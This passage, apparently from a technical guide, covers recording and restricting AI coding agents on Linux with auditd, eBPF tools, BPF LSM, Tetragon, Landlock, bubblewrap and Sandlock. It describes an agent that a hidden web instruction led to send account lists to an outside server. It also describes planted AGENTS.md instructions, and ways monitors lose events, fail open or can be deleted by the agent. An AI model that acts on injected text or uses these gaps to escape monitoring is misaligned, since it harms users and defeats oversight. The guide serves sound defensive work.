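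eAudit collects the same information with eBPF. It shortens the average record from 850 bytes to 17, partly by storing the type of event in a single byte. Each processor core gathers records in a small buffer and passes them on in batches, so the logging program doesn't have to wake for every call. Calls that matter most to an investigation, such as `execve`, are passed on without waiting for a batch. On the same two tests, eAudit used between 4% and 5% as much processor time as the test programs. It lost no events in any test on up to 12 cores, and it typically had a few hundred records in memory, of which only about four were critical. Its developers also designed the comparison, so independent tests would be welcome.

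Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, found large losses of events where Sekar and colleagues had found only delay. They ran a script that made system calls as fast as possible for 30 seconds, on virtual and physical machines with 1 to 32 cores. The Linux audit system lost nearly all events once the script reached 1% of its top speed. Even with a queue of 77,000 messages, the most the machines could take without crashing, it lost between 99.1% and 99.6% of events at full speed.

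The losses also affected programs that were not busy. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on one server, kept the first under heavy load and simulated an attack on the second. In all 120 attempts, the audit log contained no trace of the attacker's connection. Limiting each application's processor use separately made no difference, because all events pass through the same queue and service.

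The studies used different versions of Ubuntu and different loads, which may explain part of the disagreement. How long the kernel makes programs wait for space in the queue probably matters too. A long wait slows the programs until auditd catches up, while a short one lets them continue but loses records. An administrator can set the wait with `--backlog_wait_time`, but a sustained overload will still cause either slower programs or lost records.

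Jiang and colleagues' design, NoDrop, makes each thread process its own records using its own share of processor time. It lost no events and slowed applications by 6.58% on average compared with unmodified Linux. However, it needs an additional kernel module, which many administrators would hesitate to install.

Neither study ran an AI agent, and both recorded far more calls than a rule set limited to program starts, a few files and new connections would. Their slowdowns of five to eight times are therefore a poor guide to how much the rules above would slow a machine. The shared queue is a more relevant concern, because a harmless parallel build can start hundreds of programs a second, and other audit rules on the machine add events to the same queue. A sensible test is to time the project's largest build with and without the rules loaded, and to check the `lost` counter after the run with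 them. `auditctl -s` also reports the total time programs have spent waiting for the queue, which shows a slowdown even when nothing is lost.

The basic design has not changed since these studies, and current manuals still describe one kernel queue and one service that reads it. Research has moved towards replacing this arrangement. *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) concluded that the audit systems it examined were too slow to record most events of an attack before the attacker controlled the operating system. Newer tools for agents mostly use eBPF. Bao and colleagues tested theirs with Claude Code on three programming tasks and found that it added at most 8% to the running time.

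## Recording the agent's processes and traffic with eBPF

An audit rule can select an agent's processes by account or program path, but not by whether they descend from the agent's main process. An eBPF program can track which processes belong to the agent. It can also read the agent's messages to the model before they are encrypted, which auditd cannot do.

BPF began as a filter for network packets. Its extended form, eBPF, has been part of Linux since kernel 3.18, released in December 2014, according to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024). Most administrators install a tool that includes eBPF programs, such as Falco, rather than write their own.

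### How an eBPF program gets into the kernel

The eBPF project's *eBPF Documentation* describes the path from source code to a running program:

1. A developer writes the program, usually in a restricted form of C, and a compiler turns it into bytecode, the instructions of a simple virtual machine.
2. An ordinary program with the right privileges, the loader, passes the bytecode to the kernel through the `bpf` system call.
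3. The kernel's verifier examines every path the program could take. It rejects the program unless it can establish that the program always ends, stays within its own memory and never reads a variable before setting it.
4. The kernel translates the bytecode into the processor's own instructions, so that it runs about as fast as other kernel code.
5. The loader attaches the program to a point in the kernel or in an application.
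6. Whenever execution reaches that point, the kernel runs the program. The program can keep information in a map, a data structure in kernel memory, and can send records to the loader through a ring buffer.

The loader can attach an eBPF program to a tracepoint, a place in the kernel that its developers have marked for this purpose, such as where a new program starts. A kprobe attaches to almost any kernel function, but a new kernel version may change that function. A uprobe attaches to a function in an ordinary program or library, such as one that encrypts outgoing data.

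The verifier protects the kernel from faulty programs but does not check what a program is for. It will accept a program that copies every user's messages if the program meets its safety rules.

All processor cores can write to one ring buffer, which keeps events in order even if a process starts on one core and ends on another. The older perf buffer has a separate area for each core and does not preserve this order. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF ring buffer*, an eBPF program cannot reserve space when the ring buffer is full, and it does not wait. The record is lost, and the monitoring tool has to count such losses itself.

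### Who may load the programs

A process can load eBPF programs without running as root if it has the right capabilities. Linux 5.8 added `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON`, according to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. Tracing programs require both, and programs that handle network traffic require `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. The much broader `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` also permits BPF operations.

The agent's account should have none of these capabilities. An agent with the tracing capabilities could load its own eBPF program and read other users' data, including messages their software has not yet encrypted.

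Some systems let ordinary accounts load a few limited types of eBPF program. The setting `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` controls this, and Sysctl Explorer's *unprivileged_bpf_disabled* lists its values. A value of 0 lets ordinary accounts use the `bpf` system call, while 1 and 2 both forbid it. On a machine that runs agents, 1 is safer than 2 because it lasts until the next restart, whereas an administrator can reverse 2 at any time.

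The monitor's maps still need access control with this setting. A change to the Linux kernel's *bpf* code addresses cases in which a privileged process loads a program and a less privileged one reads the program's events or edits settings in its maps. The monitor should not let the agent's account do either.

### Following a process tree

To start a program on Linux, a process normally copies itself (fork), and the copy then replaces its own code with the new program (exec). An eBPF tool can follow the process tree by handling these two events and each process's exit. The sketch below uses bpftrace, a small language for writing eBPF programs.

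```
BEGIN { @tree[$1] = 1; }

tracepoint:sched:sched_process_fork /@tree[args.parent_pid]/ {
  @tree[args.child_pid] = 1;
}
tracepoint:sched:sched_process_exec /@tree[tid]/ {
  printf("%d started %s\n", pid, str(args.filename));
}
tracepoint:sched:sched_process_exit /@tree[tid]/ {
  delete(@tree[tid]);
}
```

`@tree` is a map of process numbers, and `$1` is the number of the terminal's shell from which the developer will start the harness. The condition between slashes makes the kernel skip events from all other processes. If the shell is process 4100, a session could go like this:

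| Event | Change to the map | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The script starts | Adds 4100 | None |
| 4100 forks 4120, which starts the harness | Adds 4120 | `4120 started /usr/local/bin/claude` |
| 4120 forks 4177, which starts a shell | Adds 4177 | `4177 started /bin/bash` |
| 4177 forks 4178, which starts npm | Adds 4178 | `4178 started /usr/bin/npm` |
| An editor outside the tree forks 4190 | None | None |
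| 4177 ends before npm does | Removes 4177 | None |

npm stays in the map after its parent ends because it has its own entry. The method also works when the agent runs in the developer's own session, where audit filters do not help.

The script has to start before the harness, or it will miss processes that are already running. A real tool would search for those first. The script also has to reliably remove entries for processes that have exited, because Linux reuses process IDs and a leftover entry could make an unrelated program appear to belong to the agent.

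Recording file activity takes more work. A `write` call identifies its file only by a number that the kernel assigned when the process opened the file. The detector for malicious model files in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) therefore keeps a second map, which links each number to a path.

### AgentSight

A process tree can show that a shell ran `npm test`, but not what the user asked for or what the model replied. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records both the agent's processes and its exchanges with the model, without changing the agent. It attaches uprobes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the functions in the OpenSSL encryption library that send and receive data, to copy requests before encryption and responses after decryption. Other eBPF programs follow the agent's process tree and record events such as program starts, file opens and connections.

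AgentSight then uses three signals to match a response from the model with the actions that follow it:

- **Descent:** the process belongs to the agent's tree.
- **Time:** the action comes within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command from the response appears in the system call.

If the model asks for `npm test` and the harness runs it immediately, all three signals link the command to the request. If the harness first asks the developer for permission, the time window will usually have closed before the command starts. A file that a test opens half a minute later also falls outside the window, and the model may never have mentioned it, so only process descent links the file access to the request.

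Finally, a second language model assesses the combined record and gives a confidence score. Zheng, Yu and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In the first, an agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README led it to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the task.

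In the second case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six Claude Code subagents worked on one code repository, and the record showed some of them waiting for one another because of locked files.

These cases show that the combined record can explain an incident. The evaluation includes no error rates, so it's unclear how often the second model would raise a false alarm during ordinary builds. The second model also reads whatever text the attacker planted, so its verdict should not be the only safeguard.

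AgentSight has since become a general monitoring tool. The open-source project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, lists support for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and several other agents. Claude Code and Node.js contain their own copies of the encryption library, so a probe on the system's shared copy captures nothing from them. The tool's `record` command therefore looks for the encryption functions inside the agent's program file. eBPF does not work for Cursor because its encryption functions are hard to locate and AgentSight does not interpret its message format. AgentSight instead reads the session files that Cursor saves, which are less independent evidence because the monitored software writes them.

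The probes need root, but `record` runs the agent as the ordinary user. A developer who starts it with `sudo` still needs an account with administrator rights, and the agent runs under that account. It is safer for an administrator to run the monitor as a separate service. By default, `record` also saves each session in the current directory. If that is a project folder, the agent can usually delete the file even if root owns it.

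### Actions that continue outside the process tree

AgentSight loses track of an action when it passes through a file to an unrelated process. In the earlier cron example, cron runs the agent's script an hour later, long after the time window has closed.

AgentLoupe attaches labels to the things that an agent touches. Bao and colleagues also capture traffic at the encryption functions. When an eBPF program recognises a new prompt, it assigns a number, the label, to the thread that sent it. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

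1. A new process inherits its parent's label.
2. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label.
3. A process that later opens or executes the file takes on the file's label.
4. Network sockets pass labels in a similar way when processes exchange data.

The labels are in eBPF maps, so the kernel needs no modification. In the cron case, the script still had its label when cron opened and ran it, and the resulting network connection received the same label, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection to the exchange with the model that had produced the script. In a second case, one session wrote a harmful instruction into `AGENTS.md` and a later session read and followed it, and the file's label linked the two sessions.

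If every contact spread a label permanently, much of the system would soon be connected to the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by giving each independent prompt a new label and recording its link to the previous one. It also prevents older labels from replacing newer ones, blocks and logs transfers between sessions, and lets the user set an expiry time. Bao and colleagues have not measured how many false links remain or how many real ones AgentLoupe misses. They argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would fail in both cases, but leave a direct comparison to future work.

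*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks only processes and files and does not read model traffic. It starts by marking the agent's process. Child processes inherit the mark, a successful write passes it to a file, and a successful read passes it from the file to another process. Opening a file without reading it does not pass the mark. A renamed file keeps its mark because the mark belongs to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, not its name.

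A further rule connects a process to its parent when the process ends. Their test shows why this is useful:

```
agent (1001)
  -> agent_task.sh (1002)
  -> writes intermediate_config.tmp
  -> mv (1003) renames it to target_cpuinfo
  -> cat (1004) reads it and ends
  -> file_monitor.sh (1005), the parent of cat
```

The monitoring script was not part of the agent and did not read the file itself. Agent-Warden connected it to the agent when `cat` ended. Langfuse, a tool that records events reported by the agent application, had no record of this continuation. Agent-Warden rebuilt the expected chain in all 30 runs with each of its two storage methods on each of two processor types. Cui and colleagues had designed the scenario around the rules, so the result confirms that the rules work as written but is weak evidence of accuracy on a busy machine.

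The rule about parents can produce false links because a parent may not use what its child read. A marked process also stays marked, so a backup service that reads an agent's file once could pass the mark to many unrelated files.

The two storage methods differ in how they handle clean-up:

- **Warden-Hash** keeps the marks of processes in a shared map, with process numbers as keys. It works on older kernels, but the tool has to delete entries and guard against reused numbers.
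- **Warden-Local** attaches marks to the kernel's own objects for processes and files. When the kernel discards an object, the mark disappears with it.

This automatic clean-up can also remove a mark too early. The kernel may discard a file's inode from memory when memory is short, even though the file is still on disk, and a restart clears all inodes from memory. An agent's script that runs weeks later may therefore have lost its mark. Agent-Warden also does not cover data passed through pipes, network connections, memory-mapped files or io_uring.

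### What the recording costs

Zheng, Yu and colleagues measured AgentSight with Claude Code 1.0.62 on Linux 6.14. Bao and colleagues repeated similar tasks with Claude Code 2.1.150 on Linux 7.0 and also tested AgentLoupe, with and without its labels. The table shows how much each tool increased total running time.

| Task | AgentSight, 2025 | AgentSight, 2026 | AgentLoupe without labels | AgentLoupe |
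|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compile a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | -0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's published figure of less than 3% is the average of the first column. Zheng, Yu and colleagues ran each task three times and Bao and colleagues five times, and the model's response times vary between runs, so small differences in the table may be chance. The 4.9% for writing code, for example, is just over a second. The increase from AgentLoupe's labels during compilation is more convincing, since a compiler opens and writes many files and AgentLoupe has to do work each time.

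Agent-Warden measured overhead with a synthetic test that repeatedly started processes and read, wrote and renamed files. On a PC processor, Warden-Hash added 0.2% to the running time and Warden-Local 1.1%, both within the normal variation between runs. On a slower ARM processor, both added 3.5%. These results give no reason to choose one method over the other for speed.

These tests suggest that a developer would hardly notice eBPF recording during ordinary work. None of them compared the tools with auditd under the small set of rules in the previous section, so they don't show whether eBPF would be faster.

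### Choosing between eBPF and auditd

| | auditd | eBPF |
|---|---|---|
| What it can record | System calls and file access, in a fixed format | Data available at the chosen kernel or application functions, including decrypted traffic |
| How it selects the agent | Account, login identifier or program path | The same properties, or the process tree |
| Filtering in the kernel | Rules compare a fixed set of fields | The program can apply its own logic and shorten the record |
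| When its buffer is full | Programs wait for space, and the kernel counts lost records | With a ring buffer, the record is lost at once, and the tool must count losses |
| Kernel version | Current distributions include it | AgentSight needs 4.1 or later and recommends 5.0; AgentLoupe needs 5.17 |
| Upkeep | Rules and storage settings | Rules, storage and programs that depend on the kernel and the agent |

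Filtering in the kernel saves time because an eBPF program can discard irrelevant file accesses instead of copying them to a user-space program. If the process tree is in a map, the eBPF program can also keep following it when the ring buffer is full. The log will have gaps, but the tool will still recognise the agent's later processes.

Kernel requirements depend on the features a tool uses. AgentLoupe needs Linux 5.17 or later because it scans long messages with a function that loops in a way the verifier accepts. Agent-Warden uses the kernel's description of its data structures to adapt a compiled program to compatible kernel versions. This reduces maintenance, but kprobes may still need changes after a kernel update.

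Capturing model traffic adds maintenance. A harness update can move the encryption functions or replace the encryption library, and a provider can change its message format. Prompts may then silently disappear from the log even though process events are still recorded. A short test session with a known prompt and command after each update would reveal the missing prompts.

If the agent has its own account, auditd is the simpler way to record program starts, configuration changes and connections. An administrator can lock auditd's rules until the next reboot, but eBPF has no single equivalent setting. eBPF is more useful when the agent shares the developer's account or when investigators need the whole process tree. An organisation can also run both and use auditd to record changes to the eBPF tool's files.

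### The privacy cost of decrypted traffic

The harness often adds source code, earlier messages and tool output to what the developer typed, and any of these can include passwords or customer data. The captured HTTP headers may also contain the harness's credential for the model provider. eunomia-bpf therefore advises users to treat AgentSight's logs and databases as sensitive. `record` saves them in the current directory by default, so a developer could accidentally upload them with the rest of a project.

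The choice of probes affects whose data the tool collects. A uprobe on a shared encryption library can run for any program that uses the library, including a mail client. A filter on the process tree excludes the mail client but still includes package managers and other programs the agent starts. If the tool sends its records to a second language model on a remote server, another company may receive the prompts and secrets in those records.

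Elastic's collector avoids much of this exposure by leaving out prompts, responses and file contents. An organisation using eBPF can similarly record only processes, file paths and connections, as Agent-Warden largely does. File names and network addresses still reveal something about a person's work, but far less than complete conversations. Continuous capture of model traffic is easiest to justify on test machines with invented data. On developers' machines, organisations should capture this traffic only for specific investigations, notify staff, keep the recordings for a short time and let few people read them.

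## Blocking actions in the Linux kernel

auditd and the eBPF tools described so far record what an agent's processes do but don't stop them. Linux can also block an action, in one of two ways. The kernel can refuse the operation before it happens, and the program then receives an error and carries on. Or a monitor can kill the process when the operation begins, in which case the process ends but the operation may still take effect.

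### A refusal by BPF LSM, step by step

BPF LSM programs run before an operation takes place, at the same kernel hooks as the security modules SELinux and AppArmor, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_LSM*.

Suppose Claude Code runs under a developer's account, `mlopez`, and a package loaded by `npm test` tries to read the developer's SSH key.

1. The test process calls `openat` with the path `/home/mlopez/.ssh/id_ed25519`.
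2. The kernel finds the file and checks its permissions. The account owns the file, so this check passes.
3. The kernel reaches the `file_open` hook and runs the eBPF program attached to it.
4. The program looks for the process in a map of the agent's processes and for the file in a map of blocked files.
5. It finds both, puts a record in the ring buffer and returns `-EPERM`.
6. The kernel abandons the operation. `openat` returns the error, and the process never gets access to the file.
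7. The monitor reads the record and adds a line to its log.
8. The test fails with "operation not permitted", and the harness passes that text to the model.

The sketch below covers steps 3 to 5, without the log record and the definitions of the maps.

```c
SEC("lsm/file_open")
int BPF_PROG(refuse_open, struct file *file, int ret)
{
    struct file_id id = {};
    __u32 pid = bpf_get_current_pid_tgid() >> 32;

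    if (ret != 0)
        return ret;              /* an earlier program refused */
    if (!bpf_map_lookup_elem(&agent_pids, &pid))
        return 0;                /* not one of the agent's processes */

    id.dev = file->f_inode->i_sb->s_dev;
    id.ino = file->f_inode->i_ino;
    if (bpf_map_lookup_elem(&blocked_files, &id))
        return -EPERM;
    return 0;
}
```

The first test returns any refusal from an earlier eBPF program, as in the example in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020). A return value of 0 means only that this program doesn't block the action. Returning 0 can't grant access that the file's permissions or another security module deny.

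The sketch identifies a file by its device and inode number, so the rule still applies after someone renames the file. But many programs save a file by writing a new one and moving it into place, and the rule doesn't apply to the new file because its inode is different. A path-based rule covers whatever file is at that path, but not the same file at another path. Paths are usually better for credentials, which tend to stay in well-known places.

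An administrator can use a cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together, instead of a map of processes. New processes start in their parent's cgroup. According to eBPF Docs, the return values are reversed when a program is attached to a cgroup, so 0 refuses the operation and 1 allows it. The sketch above would therefore refuse ordinary operations if it were attached to a cgroup unchanged.

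A BPF LSM program stays active only while its link exists. The link is the kernel object that connects the program to the hook. If the monitor crashes, the kernel normally removes both the link and the program, so the control fails open. A monitor can prevent this by pinning the link, which gives it a name in the BPF file system and keeps it in place after the monitor exits. To check whether a product still blocks actions when its monitor isn't running, an administrator can stop its service on a test machine and try to open a blocked file.

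### vigil

The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research institute, offers vigil, an open-source monitor that works this way. The institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* lists three hooks, which run when a process opens a file, makes a connection or starts a program. vigil's eBPF programs compare the path or address with a map of blocked entries and return `-EPERM` if they find a match. A service outside the kernel loads the rules, writes the log and can show events on a local web page.

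vigil needs Linux 5.7 or later and a kernel that starts BPF LSM at boot. This command lists the active security modules:

```
cat /sys/kernel/security/lsm
```

If `bpf` is missing, the administrator has to add it to the `lsm=` boot parameter and restart the machine. Vector Institute's instructions set the parameter to `lsm=bpf`. However, the parameter replaces the kernel's default list, so this value would leave out AppArmor and Landlock on a machine that uses them. It is safer to copy the existing list and add `bpf` at the end. The bestpractices.dev entry for AegisBPF, a similar tool, gives the requirement as `lsm=...,bpf`.

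A vigil profile for this developer could look like this:

```yaml
name: coding-agent
version: "1.0"
default_policy: allow
entry_comm: claude
denied_paths:
  - /home/mlopez/.ssh/**
  - /**/.aws/credentials
allowed_networks:
  - 127.0.0.0/8
  - ::1/128
  - 203.0.113.0/24
allowed_commands:
  - claude
  - node
  - git
```

`entry_comm` is the name of the agent's first process, and vigil follows the process tree from there. Vector Institute's sample also lists `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers every IPv4 address, as an allowed network. Anyone who copies the sample has to remove that entry to restrict connections.

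Several points need a test before anyone relies on such a profile:

- **Other programs.** Vector Institute describes the process-tree filter as a way to limit which events vigil reports. Its outline of the refusals mentions only the blocked paths and addresses. The developer should check that an SSH client started outside the agent can still read the key.
- **Unlisted destinations.** The default policy in the profile is `allow`, as in vigil's built-in profile for Claude Code. A connection to an address outside the listed networks will show whether vigil refuses it.
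- **First attempts.** According to Vector Institute's *vigil*, the service compares events with the profile and writes its decisions to the map that the hooks read. If the service first learns of an address from an event, the first connection might go through before the entry is in the map.
- **IPv6.** The outline mentions a map of blocked IPv4 addresses, so the test should include an IPv6 address as well.

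None of the three hooks runs when a program deletes or renames a file. vigil can keep an agent from reading a key, but it can't stop `rm` from deleting one unless it blocks `rm` from starting. To block deletion and renaming directly, a product also has to attach programs to the LSM hooks that cover those actions.

### Killing the process

Before BPF LSM was widely available, monitors often killed the offending process instead of blocking its action. An eBPF program sent the process `SIGKILL`, a signal that processes can't ignore. In *Signaling from within*, Haesbaert describes how Elastic tested this method for older kernels and for processors on which BPF LSM did not yet work. In one test, an eBPF program killed `touch` as it tried to create a file, but an empty file remained on the disk.

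The kernel acts on a signal just before it returns from the system call to the program. By then it has usually carried out the call. Some file systems look for a pending `SIGKILL` before they write data and give up if they find one, but Btrfs does not. Haesbaert's results, on kernels 6.1 and 6.5, show how much depends on the operation:

| Operation in progress when the signal arrives | Btrfs | tmpfs and ext4 | XFS |
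|---|---|---|---|
| Delete, rename or shorten a file | Happens | Happens | Happens |
| Change a file's permissions or create a link to it | Happens | Happens | Happens |
| Write to a file | Happens | Stopped | Stopped |

A write to a pipe also succeeded, but an attempt to create a new process failed. The process that attempted the action was killed in every case, so a log that records only the kill would make a successful deletion look blocked.

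Killing a process is acceptable when the main danger is what it would do next. A process killed while opening a private key normally ends before it can read the contents, and a killed cryptocurrency miner does no further work. Killing does not reliably stop a process from deleting or changing files, or from sending data out through a pipe.

Killing a process also gives the agent less information than returning an error. The harness typically receives only exit code 137, which means that signal 9 ended the process, with no file name or reason. If the harness edits files from within its own process, a rule that covers that process can end the whole session. However, a program that receives an error may ignore it and continue. Killing a script is better if it would otherwise fail to write a backup and then delete the original.

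Tetragon, an open-source monitor built on eBPF, offers both methods. Its policies name a kernel function, filters for the process and the arguments, and an action. Tetragon's *Selectors* describes the actions that matter here:

- `Override` returns an error in place of running the function.
- `Sigkill` ends the process, and `Signal` sends it any chosen signal.
- `Post` reports the event, which Tetragon does by default. A rate limit can reduce repeated reports.

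The following policy refuses to open anything in the developer's `.ssh` directory for Claude Code and the processes it starts:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v1alpha1
kind: TracingPolicy
metadata:
  name: "agent-ssh-keys"
spec:
  kprobes:
  - call: "security_file_open"
    syscall: false
    args:
    - index: 0
      type: "file"
    selectors:
    - matchBinaries:
      - operator: "In"
        values: ["/usr/local/bin/claude"]
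        followChildren: true
      matchArgs:
      - index: 0
        operator: "Prefix"
        values: ["/home/mlopez/.ssh/"]
      matchActions:
      - action: Override
        argError: -1
```

The value -1 stands for `EPERM`. `followChildren` doesn't match child processes that existed before Tetragon loaded the policy, so Tetragon has to load it before the agent starts.

Tetragon's *Enforcement* notes that `Override` generally works only on system calls and the kernel's security-check functions. It can also require the kernel build option `CONFIG_BPF_KPROBE_OVERRIDE`, and without that option a policy may load but block nothing. The page warns that if `SIGKILL` is used on a `write` call, the data may still reach the file. Tetragon recommends combining the two actions when the operation must be blocked and the process killed.

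### seccomp, Landlock and namespaces

vigil and Tetragon need root. Coding agents that include a sandbox mostly rely on kernel features that an ordinary account can apply to its own processes. Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp*, compared these features for websites that run scientific programs on input from strangers. They rejected SELinux and AppArmor for that purpose because an administrator has to write and install each profile, although both are more mature and work on older kernels.

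**seccomp** filters system calls by their number and raw arguments. Its filter mode has been in Linux since version 3.5. Like an audit rule, a filter can't read text arguments, so it can forbid every `openat` but can't tell `/etc/passwd` from a temporary file. It also can't check a connection's address against a list. But the socket type is a plain number, so a filter can forbid all UDP traffic.

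**Landlock** lets a process restrict itself and all its descendants to chosen directories, with separate rights for reading, writing and executing files. The process can add restrictions later but never remove any. Landlock arrived in Linux 5.13, and version 6.7 added rules that restrict TCP connections by port but not by address. Brandt and colleagues point out that Landlock doesn't restrict UDP, so they use a seccomp filter to do that. Files that the process opened before the rules took effect stay accessible, so a harness should apply the rules before it starts untrusted code.

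**Namespaces** give a process its own view of part of the system. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the parts that Linux can separate, including processes, network, mounted file systems and user accounts. Containers use namespaces, and so does bubblewrap, a small program that starts one command in a restricted view. This command runs the developer's tests:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / --dev /dev --proc /proc --tmpfs /tmp \
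  --bind /home/mlopez/shop /home/mlopez/shop \
  --tmpfs /home/mlopez/.ssh \
  --unshare-net --unshare-pid --die-with-parent \
  --chdir /home/mlopez/shop npm test
```

bubblewrap makes the whole file system readable, allows changes only in the project and in a temporary `/tmp`, and puts an empty directory where the SSH keys would be. With `--unshare-net`, the tests have no outside network. They can still start a server and connect to it on the same loopback address, but they can't reach a database that listens on the host's loopback address. Local services that communicate through socket files remain reachable if those files are visible, so they may need hiding too. Some Linux distributions limit namespaces for ordinary accounts, and bubblewrap then fails until an administrator permits it.

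| | Files | Programs | Network | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPF LSM | Any file, by path or inode | Can refuse a particular program | Addresses and ports | Root |
| seccomp | Types of operation, without paths | Can forbid starting programs, but not a particular one | Types of socket, without addresses | The process or its launcher |
| Landlock | Reading and writing below chosen paths | Can limit which files may run | TCP ports; no UDP | The process or its launcher |
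| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Which directories are visible and which are writable | Any program in the visible file system | The host's network or none | The launcher |

A sandbox protects only against processes that run inside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* gives the example of IronClaw, an agent that runs tools in a closed WebAssembly environment when it calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server. An administrator should check which processes run inside the sandbox in any harness. Local MCP servers and agent hooks still run with all the rights of the agent's account if the sandbox covers only shell commands.

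### Fixed rules and a supervisor in Sandlock

Neither Landlock nor seccomp can allow connections to one host while blocking another. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds a supervisor, an ordinary process that makes the decisions the kernel rules can't express. Sandlock needs no root access or container image, but it won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12.

Sandlock first converts every rule it can into Landlock or seccomp rules. These cover readable and writable directories, TCP ports and forbidden system calls, and the kernel applies them without involving the supervisor. For the remaining decisions, seccomp pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor. A connection to a listed host goes like this:

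1. At the start, Sandlock looks up the address of each permitted hostname and keeps it for the whole run.
2. A process inside the sandbox calls `connect`, and the kernel pauses the call.
3. The supervisor copies the destination address and compares the copy with the list.
4. If the address is listed, the supervisor makes the connection itself, on the process's socket and with the copied address. Otherwise the call fails.

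Working from a copy prevents another thread in the sandbox from changing the address between the check and the connection. If Sandlock can't check a call safely, it refuses the call.

The supervisor can also send web requests through a local proxy to restrict them by method, host and path. For encrypted requests, the programs in the sandbox must trust Sandlock's own certificate. Sandlock can optionally keep all file changes separate until the command ends, so the user can inspect them and accept or discard them.

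Wang and Zheng ran ten simple checks, such as reading a file outside the permitted directories, and Sandlock behaved as configured in all of them. On a six-core workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of `/bin/echo`, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same command. The difference matters for an agent that starts dozens of short commands a minute. The table shows results from the Redis database and from a test that exchanged short network messages.

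| | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Redis response time, 99th percentile | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | About three times as long |
| Network exchange of 256 bytes, median | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis test used only Sandlock's default fixed rules, so its result is weak evidence about the supervisor. In the network test, the supervisor handled every message and added about 35 microseconds to each exchange. This delay is negligible for a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but it could slow tests that send many small messages to a local database.

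The measurements don't include a build or a package installation. When the option that holds back file changes is on, each file the installer opens goes through the supervisor by default, and an installation can involve tens of thousands of files. All the results come from one machine, and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine instead of Sandlock for hostile code from many customers on shared hardware.

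### Coding agents that include a sandbox

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents in their July 2026 versions. Only three included a sandbox based on operating system features, and in Claude Code the user has to turn it on. The paper's analysis of Claude Code used a publicly circulated copy of the source.

| Agent | Sandbox for commands on the user's computer |
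|---|---|
| Codex | bubblewrap on Linux, with Landlock as an older alternative; native sandboxes on macOS and Windows |
| Gemini CLI | bubblewrap or several kinds of container on Linux; native sandboxes on macOS and Windows |
| Claude Code | bubblewrap on Linux and a native sandbox on macOS, if the user turns it on |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | A choice of containers or bubblewrap |
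| Hermes | None for local commands; can run them in a container or on another machine |
| Pi | None built in; available as an extension |
| Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Aider, OpenClaw | None |

Codex starts commands with the file system read-only except for chosen directories, and with separate network, user and process namespaces. It also keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only inside a writable project, which protects the agent's configuration and the repository's Git hooks but also prevents `git commit` from writing to `.git` inside the sandbox. Gemini CLI removes environment variables that look like credentials before it runs a command. A file rule in the kernel wouldn't keep these variables from a child process, because the process receives them without opening a file.

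Pi's developers deliberately omitted a sandbox, arguing in their documentation that a partial one inside the agent's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to running commands in a separate process under kernel restrictions, as Codex does. Barbaste and colleagues found that the size of an agent's codebase doesn't predict whether it has a sandbox. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code but no sandbox for local commands. Its developers focused instead on detecting harmful commands and injected text.

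An organisation that allows several agents can't rely on each one having its own sandbox. It can start all of them through the same bubblewrap or Sandlock command, or apply BPF LSM rules to every agent's process tree.

### macOS and Windows

On macOS, Codex and Gemini CLI restrict file and network access with the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, which they start through `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec`. *SideKernel* (2026) proposes a small virtual machine for coding agents on macOS as an alternative. On Windows, Codex and Gemini CLI start commands with a restricted token, a reduced set of rights that Windows checks against each file's permissions. Apple's Endpoint Security framework notifies approved security software of program starts and file access, and lets it block some of these operations. The `eslogger` command writes the events as JSON. Windows can record program starts in its Security log, including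 their command lines if an administrator enables that option. Microsoft's free Sysmon tool also records network connections and some file events.

### A short list of refusals for a coding agent

The developer in the earlier example needs Claude Code to edit a JavaScript project, install packages, run tests and push changes. The agent shares the developer's account, so ordinary file permissions don't separate the two. Three kinds of fixed refusal cover the most serious risks without blocking much of this work:

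| The agent's processes may not | Suitable control | Ordinary work that this affects |
|---|---|---|
| Open SSH keys or cloud credentials | BPF LSM, or a bubblewrap view without those files | `git push` over SSH fails, so the agent needs its own limited credential |
| Change the harness's settings, hook programs or the shell's startup files | Landlock or a read-only bubblewrap view | The harness can't save a new permission rule when the user clicks "always allow" |
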